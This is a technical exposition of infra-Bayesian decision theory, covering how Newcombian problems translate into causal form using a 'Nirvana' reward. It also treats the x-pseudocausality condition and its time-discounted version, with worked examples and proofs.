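The same argument lets us describe the whole translation at once. Diffractor describes it as hard-coding every possible policy into an environment and sending the agent to Nirvana if it behaves differently from the hard-coded policy. According to Diffractor, the advantage is that the problem becomes an infra-POMDP, a much more restrictive form for which a practical algorithm is more likely to exist. The disadvantage is that the translation does not preserve some problems. It also does not supply the algorithm. Its states are entire histories, and there are far too many histories to list, so an efficient planner would still need a smaller set of states that gives the same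 results.

Treating Nirvana as a single reward of 1 also ignores delay. An agent that enters Nirvana after a billion steps gets as much as one that enters immediately, although for those billion steps its history may look the same as one that never leads there. If Nirvana gives a reward at every step from the agent's arrival onward, a late contradiction is worth less, and the condition for a faithful translation has to account for time.

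### Newcomb's problem in causal form

In Newcomb's problem, the agent may leave with nothing, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Dividing by the largest amount gives utilities of 0, about 0.001, about 0.999 and 1. The agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so there are two policies, and with a perfect predictor each leads to a single history:

Θ(take B) = { takes B, finds $1,000,000 }

Θ(take both) = { takes both, finds $1,000 }

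If the predictor is wrong, the agent's action contradicts the history that goes with her prediction, and the agent gets 1. This happens if she expects it to take only B and it takes both boxes, or if she expects it to take both and it takes only B. The table gives the value of each combination.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects B alone | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
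| Take B | 0.999 | 1 (contradiction) | 0.999 |
| Take both | 1 (contradiction) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Both policies keep their original values, and the agent takes only B. If we had filled in the money that the boxes would contain after a wrong prediction, the first row would be 0.999 and 0, and the second 1 and 0.001. In this table, which is the causal decision theorist's, taking both boxes is better in each column and in the worst case. The two tables differ only in the value of taking B alone when the predictor expects the agent to take both. This value is 0 based on the boxes' contents and 1 in the translation, which is enough to reverse the decision.

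For the second step, we need two environments:

- If the agent takes B alone, it finds $1,000,000. If it takes both boxes, it enters Nirvana.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it finds $1,000. If it takes B alone, it enters Nirvana.

Each is an ordinary environment that responds to an action. Let *q* be the probability of the environment with the million, and suppose the agent knows nothing about *q*. Taking B alone is worth 0.999*q* + (1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 1, where it equals 0.999. Taking both boxes is worth *q* + 0.001(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0, where it equals 0.001. Both policies face the same set of environments, but the worst environment for each policy is the one in which the prediction is correct. The causal form therefore reproduces the behaviour of a reliable predictor even though no environment depends on the policy.

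The argument still holds if the predictor is only 99% accurate, but we have to distinguish two kinds of error. The expected values of $990,000 and $11,000, or about 0.989 and 0.011 as utilities, already account for the predictor's ordinary mistakes. A misprediction in Appel's sense means that the predictor's whole procedure, including its 1% error rate, responds to the wrong policy. Every resulting history would require the agent to make the choice it does not in fact make. The chance of exposure is therefore 1, so the misprediction has a utility of 1 and the original utilities stay at 0.989 and 0.011. Diffractor accordingly counts Newcomb's problem as fair, because a mispredicted agent can always prove the misprediction.

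The translation differs from evidential decision theory when the agent learns something before it acts, as in counterfactual mugging after tails. If we looked only at Newcomb's problem, we might miss this difference and take the translation for evidential decision theory with the wrong predictions removed.

### How much Nirvana should be worth

Nirvana's utility doesn't have to be exactly 1 in the second step. Appel gave it infinite reward in 2020, and it could also have a large finite value. Diffractor works through Parfit's hitchhiker with a utility of *N* for Nirvana and the figures above: 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, 0.5 for surviving without paying, and 99% accuracy.

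An agent that would pay has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 if the driver responds to its real policy. If she responds to a policy of cheating, the agent dies in the desert with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 it reaches the city, where it pays, contradicts the prediction and gets *N*, so its expected value is 0.01*N*. An agent that would cheat has an expected value of 0.005 if the driver responds to its real policy and 0.99*N* if she responds to a policy of paying.

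| Value of Nirvana | Worst case for paying | Worst case for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| *N* = 100 | 0.396 | 0.005 |
| *N* = 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

With *N* = 100, both policies keep their original values. With *N* = 1, the agent still pays, but the value of paying drops from 0.396 to 0.01, because the worst case is now a driver who believes the agent won't pay. Diffractor regards this as the right answer for the wrong reason and warns that small changes to the problem would make the agent choose badly. For example, if the agent could also refuse the lift and walk, with an expected utility of 0.02, it would walk, even though accepting the lift and paying is worth almost twenty times as much in the original problem.

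To preserve the original value of paying, 0.01*N* must be at least 0.396, so *N* must be at least 39.6. A more accurate driver gives the agent less chance of exposing a wrong prediction, so *N* must be larger. At an accuracy of 99.9999%, Nirvana would have to be worth about 400,000. An infinite value covers all these cases because any positive chance of exposure, multiplied by infinity, outweighs whatever harm the misprediction does. The agent then needs to know only whether it could ever expose a wrong prediction, not how likely it is to do so. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition if the predictor has any chance of filling the box by mistake.

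Making Nirvana infinitely good does not work when the predictor is perfect. The value of being wrongly taken for a cheat is infinite as long as the driver has any chance of error, but it drops to 0 when the error rate is zero, because an agent certain to be left in the desert has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. In 2020 Appel handled this jump by recording whether a path to Nirvana is possible separately from how probable it is. A possible path with probability zero, which Appel treats as infinitesimal, then still counts as infinitely good. With this addition, every acausal problem has a counterpart built from environments, although some of those environments contain events of infinitesimal probability. The simpler 2021 framework does not use this addition.

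Using infinity has a serious drawback when an agent is unsure which problem it faces. Such an agent assigns weights to several belief functions and values a policy by the weighted average of its worst-case values under each. Suppose that under one hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, the agent will certainly not perform some act. Under a second hypothesis, with a weight of 0.9, the act is available and has a utility of only 0.1. An alternative act has a utility of 0.5 under both hypotheses.

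If contradictions are worth 1, the poor act has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the agent sensibly chooses the alternative. If contradictions are worth infinity, the poor act has infinite value, and the agent performs it. The result would be the same if the first hypothesis had a weight of one in a billion, or if it assigned the act a probability of 0.999, since any probability below 1 leaves a remainder to multiply by infinity. A single unlikely hypothesis can therefore determine the agent's choice just because it is wrong about what the agent will do.

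With a Nirvana of 1, a hypothesis can add at most its own weight to an act's value, so an implausible hypothesis has little influence. Appel prefers the finite value mainly for this reason, even though fewer problems can then be translated into causal form. Raising Nirvana's value relative to ordinary outcomes allows more problems to be translated, but it also makes the agent more willing to act against what its hypotheses predict.

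Nirvana is given a high value so that a wrong prediction is never the worst case. The value doesn't reflect the consequences of real mispredictions, which may be dreadful, as they are for the hitchhiker. Diffractor points out that an agent that planned for the best case would need the opposite, a hell that it enters when it contradicts the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, taking B alone would then be worth 0.999 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and taking both boxes would be worth 0.001 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The best cases are 0.999 and 0.001, the same as before.

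### Acts that the model considers improbable

Even a Nirvana of 1 rewards the agent for taking actions that a hypothesis assigns low probability. Whether this is harmful depends on how we write the hypothesis, as Appel shows with the cosmic ray problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory.

An agent can go left, for a utility of 0.4, or right, for a utility of 0.5. There is a small chance that cosmic rays will strike its hardware, reverse its choice and corrupt its later decisions, which reduces the utility to 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, so if it does go right, the most likely explanation is that the rays have struck. An evidential reasoner therefore treats going right as very bad news and goes left, which makes its belief that it would go left self-fulfilling.

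Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has the same belief as a single distribution, with probability 0.999 that it goes left unharmed and 0.001 that the rays send it right. Updating on going left gives 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Updating on going right gives 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, where the 0.999 comes from contradicting the forecast. The agent goes right, which happens to be the better path, but its incentive would be just as strong if the right-hand path led to disaster, because the actual consequences of going right have a weight of only 0.001 in the calculation. By the same reasoning, an agent that was almost certain it would never launch nuclear weapons would have a strong incentive to launch them.

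Appel's remedy is to stop forecasting the agent's choice and to include a separate distribution for each act. The choice of distributions depends on what we think the rays do. If going right attracts them, then in one distribution the agent is certain to go left and be unharmed, and in the other it is certain to go right and be struck. Going left gets 0.4 and 1 under the two distributions, so its worst case is 0.4. Going right gets 1 and 0, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore goes left, as it should under this assumption.

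On a more natural reading, the agent is free to form either intention, and the rays reverse it with a probability of 0.001. An agent that intends to go left then goes left unharmed with a probability of 0.999, and one that intends to go right goes right with the same probability. Going left has a worst case of 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and going right has a worst case of 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. The agent therefore goes right, this time because of the utilities of the two paths.

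If even one distribution assigns an act a high probability, most of the reward for being unpredictable disappears, because the worst case then usually comes from that distribution. But it can still come from a distribution that assigns the act a low probability, if the utility there is low enough. In Appel's example, one distribution assigns a policy probability 1 and utility 0.8, while another assigns it probability 0.3 and utility 0.1. After the update, the second distribution gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, which is less than 0.8, so the policy's value is 0.73.

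Other decision theories have rules with a similar effect. In modal decision theory, where agents reason using formal proofs, an agent that proves it will not take some action takes that action. This rule prevents an action from looking bad merely because the agent has ruled it out, but only when the agent has such a proof. The infra-Bayesian update has the same effect to a smaller degree whenever every distribution in a hypothesis assigns an act a low probability. Appel argues that an agent should in any case be completely uncertain about its own choice, because it can look up its model's forecast and then do something else, much as an opponent with more computing power could.

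A belief function already meets this requirement because it has a separate set of distributions for every policy. When we translate it, the distributions in Θ(π′) give the policy π′ a probability of 1, so an agent that follows π′ cannot contradict them. The reward for improbable acts therefore cannot raise any policy above its original value. The danger arises when someone starts from a single joint forecast of the agent and its surroundings and conditions on the agent's policy to predict what would follow.

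## The trade-off between the effect of a misprediction and the chance to expose it

Letting the predictor err lowers a policy's value only if some wrong prediction harms the agent more than the chance of reaching Nirvana helps. This depends on how likely the agent is to expose the error, how much the error changes events, and how much ordinary outcomes are worth compared with Nirvana. Appel combined these quantities in one inequality and illustrated it with a story about the Egyptian god Anubis.

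### A judgement that depends on a rare situation

A devout Buddhist dies in Egypt and wakes up before Anubis, who judges the dead. Those he favours go to a pleasant afterlife, and the monster Ammit devours the rest. Anubis decides entirely by what the Buddhist would do in a situation that has only a small probability ε of arising in the afterlife.

Appel doesn't describe the situation. To put numbers on the story, let ε be 0.01, and suppose that one in a hundred of the dead slips past Anubis into the afterlife and finds an unguarded treasure there. Anubis judges the other ninety-nine by predicting what they would have done with the treasure. He admits those who would leave it and condemns those who would take it. The afterlife has a utility of 0.9, with or without the treasure, and being devoured has a utility of 0. The belief function is then

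Θ(leave) = { 0.99 (admitted) + 0.01 (finds treasure, leaves it) }

Θ(take) = { 0.99 (devoured) + 0.01 (finds treasure, takes it) }

A policy of leaving the treasure is worth 0.9, and a policy of taking it is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

Suppose Anubis wrongly believes that an honest agent would take the treasure. With probability 0.99, Ammit devours the agent. With probability 0.01, the agent finds the treasure, leaves it, contradicts the prediction and enters Nirvana. The misprediction is therefore worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Compared with a correct judgement, the agent loses 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 by being devoured and gains only 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001 by entering Nirvana. After the translation, honesty is worth 0.01 and theft 0.009, so the agent has almost no reason to be honest.

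One remedy is to make the prediction matter less. Suppose Anubis relies mostly on other evidence, so that a predicted thief is devoured with an overall probability of *c* and otherwise enters the afterlife. An honest agent whom he predicts to be a thief then gets (0.99 − *c*) × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901 − 0.9*c*. This is at least 0.9, the value under a correct prediction, if *c* is no more than about 0.0011.

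The other remedy is to make ordinary outcomes matter less relative to Nirvana. If Anubis relies on the prediction as heavily as before but the afterlife is worth only 0.01, an honest agent gets 0.01 from a correct judgement and the same amount from a wrong one, where it all comes from the one-in-a-hundred chance of Nirvana.

We can combine the two remedies by letting the afterlife be worth *v*. A wrong judgement does no harm if (0.99 − *c*)*v* + 0.01 ≥ *v*, which we can rearrange as

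0.01 ≥ *v* × (0.01 + *c*).

The left side is the chance of exposing the error. The right side is the highest ordinary utility multiplied by the total probability of events that would have been impossible or less likely under a correct prediction. These events are the theft of the treasure, which an honest agent would never commit, and the additional devouring.

| Utility of the afterlife (*v*) | Largest harmless chance of wrongful devouring (*c*) |
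|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the afterlife is worth as much as Nirvana, the agent gains nothing from exposing an error, so no chance of exposure can make up for a chance of wrongful devouring. If the afterlife is worth half as much as Nirvana, the chance of wrongful devouring can be as large as the chance of exposure. If it is worth a hundredth as much, the chance of wrongful devouring can be ninety-nine times the chance of exposure.

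### Measuring the effect of an error

To extend the inequality to other problems, we need a general measure of how much a wrong prediction changes the probabilities of events. Appel uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

d(μ, ν) = max over events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

(With infinitely many events, the maximum becomes a supremum, the least number that no difference exceeds.) Take two weather forecasts as an example.

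| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ν | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The forecasts differ most over whether it will rain, to which μ gives 0.2 and ν gives 0.4, so their distance is 0.2. We can also add the smaller number in each column to get the probability the forecasts share, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and subtract their sum from 1. The distance is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one forecast into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible outcome in common.

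If every utility lies between 0 and *x*, the expected utilities under two distributions at distance *d* differ by at most *x* × *d*. With the two forecasts, someone who values rain at *x* and other weather at 0 has an expected utility of 0.2*x* under μ and 0.4*x* under ν. The difference of 0.2*x* is the largest possible for these forecasts.

In a decision problem, μ is a distribution that could result from a wrong prediction, and we compare it with Θ(π′), the set of distributions that could result from a correct one. The distance from μ to this set is the distance to its nearest member:

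d(μ, Θ(π′)) = min { d(μ, ν) : ν ∈ Θ(π′) }.

In the Anubis story, each set has one member. If a predicted thief is devoured with probability *c*, the outcome distributions for a wrong and a correct prediction overlap by only 0.99 − *c*, the shared probability of entering the afterlife after being judged. The distance between them is therefore 0.01 + *c*, the quantity in the inequality.

The distance is never less than the chance of exposure. Exposure happens only in histories that the agent's real policy could not produce. These histories have zero probability under any correct prediction, so all of their probability under a misprediction counts toward the distance. Any further distance comes from changes in the probabilities of histories that the agent could have produced, such as the wrongful devouring. The agent cannot contradict the prediction in those histories, so they keep their ordinary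 utility, however low.

### The definition of x-pseudocausality

Appel's general condition is called *x-pseudocausality*, where *x* is a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. A belief function Θ is x-pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′, every μ in Θ(π) and every utility function U with values from 0 to 1,

E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′) ≥ Θ(π′)(min(U, x)).

The left side is the value of a misprediction. On the right, min(U, *x*) is the utility function clipped at *x*, so any utility above *x* counts as *x*. When *x* is 1, clipping changes nothing, and the inequality is the definition of pseudocausality from the previous section.

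We only need to check utility functions that never exceed *x*, even though the left side uses the unclipped utilities. Clipping U on the left too could only lower that side, so if the inequality holds for the clipped function, it also holds for the original. A problem is therefore x-pseudocausal exactly when no misprediction is worse than a correct prediction for any agent whose ordinary utilities lie between 0 and *x*. A problem that meets the condition for one value of *x* also meets it for every smaller value.

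For crisp belief functions, Appel proved that an inequality without any utility function is equivalent:

μ(h ≁ π′) ≥ *x* · d(μ, Θ(π′)) for all π, π′ and μ ∈ Θ(π).

The condition requires the chance of exposure to be at least *x* times the effect of the misprediction. To find the largest *x* that a problem allows, we divide the chance of exposure by the effect for each misprediction that has one, and take the smallest result. In the original Anubis story, this is 0.01/1 = 0.01. If nobody slipped past Anubis, a wrongly condemned agent would have no chance of exposing the error, and no positive *x* would satisfy the condition.

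If *x* is 1, the distance cannot exceed the chance of exposure. It is never smaller either, so the two are equal, and a wrong prediction may change what happens only where the agent contradicts it. For example, take the lamp that comes on half the time whatever the policy, and two policies that press different buttons when it is lit and the same button when it is dark. The chance of exposure and the distance are then both one half. Smaller values of *x* also allow other changes, up to (1 − *x*)/*x* times the chance of exposure.

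Now let the lamp depend slightly on the prediction. It comes on with probability 0.6 if the agent would press left on seeing it lit, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. Suppose the predictor mistakes an agent that would press left for one that would press right. The agent sees the lamp lit, and so exposes the error, with probability 0.4. The lamp stays dark with probability 0.6 under the wrong prediction and 0.4 under the correct one, so the two distributions share a probability of 0.4 and their distance is 0.6. The ratio is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

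For the opposite mistake, the chance of exposure and the distance are both 0.6, so the ratio is 1. Policies that also differ on the dark lamp never give a ratio below two thirds, so two thirds is the largest *x* the problem allows. The limit comes from the mistake that makes the lit lamp less likely, because the agent is then less likely to reach the situation where it could expose the mistake.

### Why the translation keeps every value

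Appel proved that if Θ is x-pseudocausal and all utilities lie between 0 and *x*, the first step of the translation leaves the worst-case value of every policy unchanged:

Θ_p(π′)(U) = Θ(π′)(U).

For crisp belief functions, we can prove this directly from the inequality about distances. Suppose the agent follows π′ while the world responds to π, and the results have distribution μ. Let ν be the member of Θ(π′) nearest to μ, and let *d* be the distance between them.

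Every history that has any probability under ν is consistent with π′, because ν describes an agent that really follows π′. The probability that μ and ν share must therefore lie on histories consistent with π′, where the misprediction keeps its ordinary utility. The rest of ν has a total probability of *d*, and no outcome is worth more than *x*, so this part adds at most *x* × *d* to the expected utility of ν. Hence

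E_ν[U] ≤ E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + *x* · *d*.

The condition says that *x* · *d* is at most μ(h ≁ π′), so

E_ν[U] ≤ E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′).

The right side is now the full value of the misprediction, including Nirvana. Since Θ(π′)(U) is the lowest expected utility in a set that contains ν, it cannot exceed E_ν[U]. Every misprediction therefore has at least the original value of π′. A correct prediction has exactly that value, so the minimum over all predictions does not change. The second step, which turns contradictions into a state, always preserves values, so the final causal problem has the same values as the original.

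The lamp that depends slightly on the prediction becomes a borderline case if a lit lamp is worth 2/3 and a dark one nothing. An agent that would press left on seeing the lamp lit gets 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is wrong, the agent has a 0.4 chance of Nirvana and otherwise gets nothing, which is also worth 0.4, so the translation preserves the value with no margin.

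If a lit lamp is worth 0.9 instead, the correct prediction gives 0.54 and the wrong one still gives 0.4, so the value falls by 0.14. The proof also gives a limit on this fall. If the highest ordinary utility is *u* and the problem is x-pseudocausal for some *x* below *u*, a misprediction lowers the value by at most *u* · *d* − μ(h ≁ π′), which is no more than (*u* − *x*) · *d*. This last bound is (0.9 − 2/3) × 0.6 = 0.14 for the lamp and (0.9 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.89 for Anubis, and both equal the actual losses. A misprediction therefore lowers the value only slightly when a problem narrowly misses the condition.

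### Why the two forms are equivalent

The proof above used the inequality about distances to show that mispredictions are harmless for all utilities up to *x*, which is the first form of the definition. The converse is less obvious because the first form allows a different worst-case ν for each utility function, while the second requires a single ν close to μ.

Appel proved the converse by comparing sets of the pairs (*m*, *b*) that infra-Bayesianism uses for updating. We can also think of it as a game. One player chooses a utility function U with values from 0 to *x*, and the other chooses ν from Θ(π′). The first player wants to make the gap

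E_ν[U] − E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)]

as large as possible, and the second wants to make it small. The first form of the condition says that the second player can keep the gap at or below the chance of exposure if she chooses after seeing U.

Because Θ(π′) is closed and convex, the minimax theorem applies, and the second player can do just as well by choosing first. So a single ν keeps the gap at or below the chance of exposure for every U. Against this ν, the first player does best by giving a utility of *x* to every history that is more likely under ν than under μ, and 0 to the others. The gap is then *x* · d(μ, ν), which is therefore at most the chance of exposure, as the second form requires.

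The two forms can disagree if Θ(π′) is not convex, even though adding weighted averages to the set doesn't change worst-case values. Suppose Θ(π′) contains only "certainly heads" and "certainly tails", μ is a fair coin, and the agent has no chance of exposing the error. For any utility function, the fair coin is at least as good as the worse of the two certainties, so the first form holds. But the fair coin is one half away from each certainty, so the second form fails. If we add all weighted averages of the two certainties, the set contains the fair coin, the distance falls to 0, and the two forms agree.

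### The role of x

The second form separates the problem from the agent's preferences. The chances of exposure and the distances depend only on the belief function, and they determine the largest *x* that the problem allows. The agent's utilities then have to stay under that *x*, on a scale where Nirvana is worth 1.

Shrinking the ordinary utilities has the same effect as increasing the value of Nirvana. If ordinary utilities go up to 0.9 and Nirvana is worth 90, dividing everything by 90 gives a highest ordinary utility of 0.01 and a Nirvana worth 1, as the original Anubis story requires. The agent's preferences among ordinary outcomes stay the same. Whether we are entitled to choose the scale this way is a separate question, and the answer affects how much we can learn about fairness from the condition.

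Any increase in Nirvana's relative value has the drawback of making the agent more willing to act against its own hypotheses. If ordinary utilities range from 0 to 0.01, the agent can gain as much by contradicting a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 as by getting the best ordinary outcome instead of the worst. If they range from 0 to 0.9, the gain would be about a ninetieth of the difference between those outcomes.

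### What the condition leaves out

The condition sets only an upper limit on the effect of a misprediction, and it doesn't depend on how much the changed events matter to the agent. Suppose a perfect predictor paints a ceiling blue or green according to what the agent would do in a room it will never enter. The chance of exposure is 0 and the distance is 1, so no positive *x* satisfies the condition, even though an agent that doesn't care about the colour loses nothing. If the predictor released a monster instead of painting the ceiling green, the chance and the distance would still be 0 and 1.

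For any particular utility function, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the lamp that depends slightly on the prediction, *x* can be at most two thirds. Suppose the agent values a dark lamp at 0.9 and a lit one at 0. If it would press right on seeing the lamp lit, a correct prediction is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The opposite prediction makes the lamp more likely to come on, but the agent enters Nirvana if it does, so the misprediction is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If it would press left, a correct prediction is worth 0.36 and a misprediction 0.94. The misprediction is worth more in both cases, so the translation preserves both policies' values even though the highest utility, 0.9, is above two thirds.

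The condition becomes necessary if we want a guarantee for every utility function between 0 and *x*. When it fails, some misprediction is worse than a correct prediction under at least one such function, and the translation lowers the value of some policy for an agent with that function. The agent may still choose correctly. For example, when a lit lamp is worth 0.9, the value of the policy of pressing left on seeing it falls from 0.54 to 0.4, but the value of pressing right remains 0.36, so the agent still prefers to press left.

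*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses a different condition, also called pseudocausality, that takes the agent's losses into account. It requires that there be an optimal policy π* such that if π* could have produced every possible outcome of another policy, that policy is also optimal. The painted ceiling passes because every policy is optimal when nobody cares about the colour. The Anubis story also passes, and would even if the chance of finding the treasure were one in a billion, because a thief might take the treasure and an honest agent never would.

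This later condition is weaker than Appel's in problems with a single distribution per policy. If π* could have produced every possible outcome of another policy, an agent following π* has no chance of exposing a false prediction that it follows the other policy. Under Appel's condition, for any positive *x*, the distance must then be 0, so the two policies give the same distribution over outcomes and both are optimal. But the later condition does not guarantee that the translation preserves values in a single round. In the Anubis story with ε = 0.01, honesty still falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The associated theorem concerns agents that face the same problem many times, so small chances of exposure can add up.

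Total variation distance also does not depend on when events happen. If a wrong judgement changes nothing for ten thousand years and then leads Ammit to devour the agent, the distance is the same as if Ammit devoured it on the first day. For an agent that discounts the future, exposing the error late may be worth too little to make up for the harm it does today.

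## The condition with time discounting

Appel noticed in 2020 that if Nirvana gave its reward step by step, discounting rewards for delay would limit the translation to predictions about situations that are neither very improbable nor very remote. Appel listed the question among the open problems in 2021 and answered it in 2022 with a theorem in a post of loosely connected results. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, gives its title as *Infra-Miscellanea* and its date as 22 April 2022.

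### Nirvana as a stream of rewards

So far, a history that reaches Nirvana has had a utility of 1 however late the agent arrives, which makes the utility function discontinuous. Suppose an agent repeats the same unrewarded action until it enters Nirvana. The later it enters, the longer its history matches the one in which it never enters. But its history has a utility of 1 whether it enters at step 10 or step 100,000, and a utility of 0 if it never enters. We therefore can't estimate the utility of the unrewarded history, even roughly, from any finite part of it.

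One consequence is that there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent may press a button once. If it presses at step *n*, it enters Nirvana with probability 1 − 2^−n and otherwise gets nothing. Pressing at step 3 is worth 0.875, and at step 10 about 0.999. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that never presses gets nothing.

Appel's alternative is to let Nirvana give a reward of 1 at every step from the agent's arrival onward. Let r_n be the reward at step *n*, which depends on the actions and observations up to and including that step. The discounted utility of a history is

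U_γ(h) = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ gives a constant reward of 1 a utility of 1. Appel's post prints the factor as 1/(1 − γ), which must be a slip, because the theorem needs utilities between 0 and 1, and with the printed factor a constant reward of 1 would have a utility of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses 1 − γ for its discounted losses.

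An agent that enters Nirvana at step *n* keeps the ordinary rewards it has already received. From then on Nirvana adds

(1 − γ) · (γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + …) = γ^n.

With γ = 0.99, Nirvana is worth 1 if the agent enters it at step 0, about 0.366 at step 100, and about 0.00004 at step 1,000.

The button problem now has a best policy. Pressing at step *n* is worth (1 − 2^−n) · γ^n. At γ = 0.9, this value is highest at step 3, where it equals 0.638. A more patient agent waits longer, until step 6 if γ = 0.99, but no agent with γ below 1 gains by waiting indefinitely.

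The change also simplifies some of the mathematics. In *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, from August 2020, Appel had to add limit points to the sets that involve Nirvana, and remarked that this complication goes away if Nirvana is a reward of 1 forever.

### Distances that take account of time

Since total variation distance takes no account of delay, Appel replaces it with a measure that does, starting with the distance between two histories,

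d_γ(h, h′) = γ^n, where *n* is the first step at which h and h′ differ.

Identical histories are at distance 0. Two histories that first differ at step *n* have the same rewards before that step. If all rewards lie between 0 and *x*, their utilities differ most when one history gives *x* at every step from *n* on and the other gives 0. The difference is therefore at most *x* · γ^n, which is *x* times their distance.

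The *Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance* d_γ(μ, ν), also known as the Wasserstein distance, extends d_γ from histories to probability distributions over histories. We can turn μ into ν by moving probability between histories, where moving an amount *p* from h to h′ counts as *p* · d_γ(h, h′). The distance d_γ(μ, ν) is the lowest possible total over all ways of turning μ into ν.

Take three histories, A, B and C, where A and B agree until step 20 and C differs from both at step 0. Let μ give A and C a probability of one half each, and let ν do the same for B and C. The way to turn μ into ν with the least discounted movement is to move one half from A to B, which gives ½ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.061 at γ = 0.9. Moving one half from A to C and one half from C to B also turns μ into ν, but gives 1. The total variation distance is ½, because it measures only how much probability has to move.

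The two distances are closely related. Let d_n(μ, ν) be the total variation distance between μ and ν when we look only at steps 0 to *n*. Then

d_γ(μ, ν) = (1 − γ) · (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …).

The discounted distance is thus a weighted average of ordinary total variation distances over increasingly long histories, with less weight on longer ones. This follows from pairing the probability in μ with that in ν so that as much as possible stays matched for as long as possible. The amount that has diverged by step *n* is then d_n. Probability that diverges at step *k* adds γ^k per unit to the discounted distance. Since γ^k equals (1 − γ)(γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …), that probability contributes to every term of the sum from step *k* onward. In the example, d_n is 0 up to step 19 and ½ from step 20, so the formula again gives ½ × 0.9²⁰.

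As γ approaches 1, the weights shift to longer stretches, and the distance between two given distributions rises towards their total variation distance.

### The discounted condition

Suppose the world responds to π while the agent follows π′, and let μ be one of the distributions in Θ(π). Let τ be the first step at which a history drawn from μ departs from π′, with γ^τ = 0 if it never does. The agent enters Nirvana at step τ, so its expected utility there is E_μ[γ^τ], which is the probability of exposure discounted for the delay before it.

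The effect of the misprediction is again the distance from μ to the nearest member of Θ(π′), now written d_γ(μ, Θ(π′)).

Now let δ(γ) be the largest amount by which *x* times the effect exceeds the discounted chance of exposure:

δ(γ) = sup [ *x* · d_γ(μ, Θ(π′)) − E_μ[γ^τ] ],

where the supremum covers all policies π and π′ and all μ in Θ(π). It is never negative, because both terms are 0 when the prediction is correct. If δ(γ) is 0, every misprediction satisfies

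E_μ[γ^τ] ≥ *x* · d_γ(μ, Θ(π′)),

which is the undiscounted condition with time taken into account on both sides.

Appel's theorem requires only that δ(γ) tend to 0 as γ tends to 1. Let Θ_c be the causal version of Θ, produced by both steps of the translation, and let U_γN be the discounted utility with a reward of 1 at every step in Nirvana. If δ(γ) tends to 0 and all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and *x*, then

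sup over π′ of | Θ(π′)(U_γ) − Θ_c(π′)(U_γN) | → 0 as γ → 1.

The convergence is uniform, meaning that for any tolerance, a single γ close enough to 1 keeps the discrepancy within that tolerance for every policy. Without uniformity, each policy's value could converge even though some policies' values were still badly distorted at every γ, and the agent might choose one of those policies. This result is Theorem 8 in Appel's 2022 post. Theorem 8 in the 2021 revision is a different result, about the first step of the translation.

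### A proof, and a bound for each discount factor

Appel states the result as a limit, but a short argument gives a bound for every γ:

Θ(π′)(U_γ) − δ(γ) ≤ Θ_c(π′)(U_γN) ≤ Θ(π′)(U_γ).

The right-hand inequality holds, as it did without discounting, because a correct prediction is among those the causal version allows.

For the left-hand inequality, take any misprediction μ. For each history h, add up the discounted rewards before step τ and replace all later rewards by zero. Call the result W(h):

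W(h) = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)).

The agent gets W(h) from its ordinary rewards and γ^τ from Nirvana, so the misprediction is worth E_μ[W] + E_μ[γ^τ].

We need to bound the difference in W between two histories that first differ at step *n*. If one departs from π′ before step *n*, the other departs at the same step, because the histories are identical until step *n*. Their rewards before the departure are equal and their later rewards are set to zero, so W is the same for both. If neither departs before step *n*, their rewards are equal up to that point, and the later rewards add between 0 and *x* · γ^n to W for each history. In both cases, the values of W differ by at most *x* times the distance between the histories.

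Let ν be the distribution in Θ(π′) nearest to μ. If we turn μ into ν by the cheapest route, each bit of probability we move changes its contribution to the average of W by at most *x* times the cost of moving it. Therefore

E_ν[W] ≤ E_μ[W] + *x* · d_γ(μ, ν).

Under ν the agent really does follow the predicted policy, so no history departs from π′ and W is simply U_γ. By the definition of δ(γ), *x* · d_γ(μ, ν) is at most E_μ[γ^τ] + δ(γ). Hence

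E_ν[U_γ] ≤ E_μ[W] + E_μ[γ^τ] + δ(γ).

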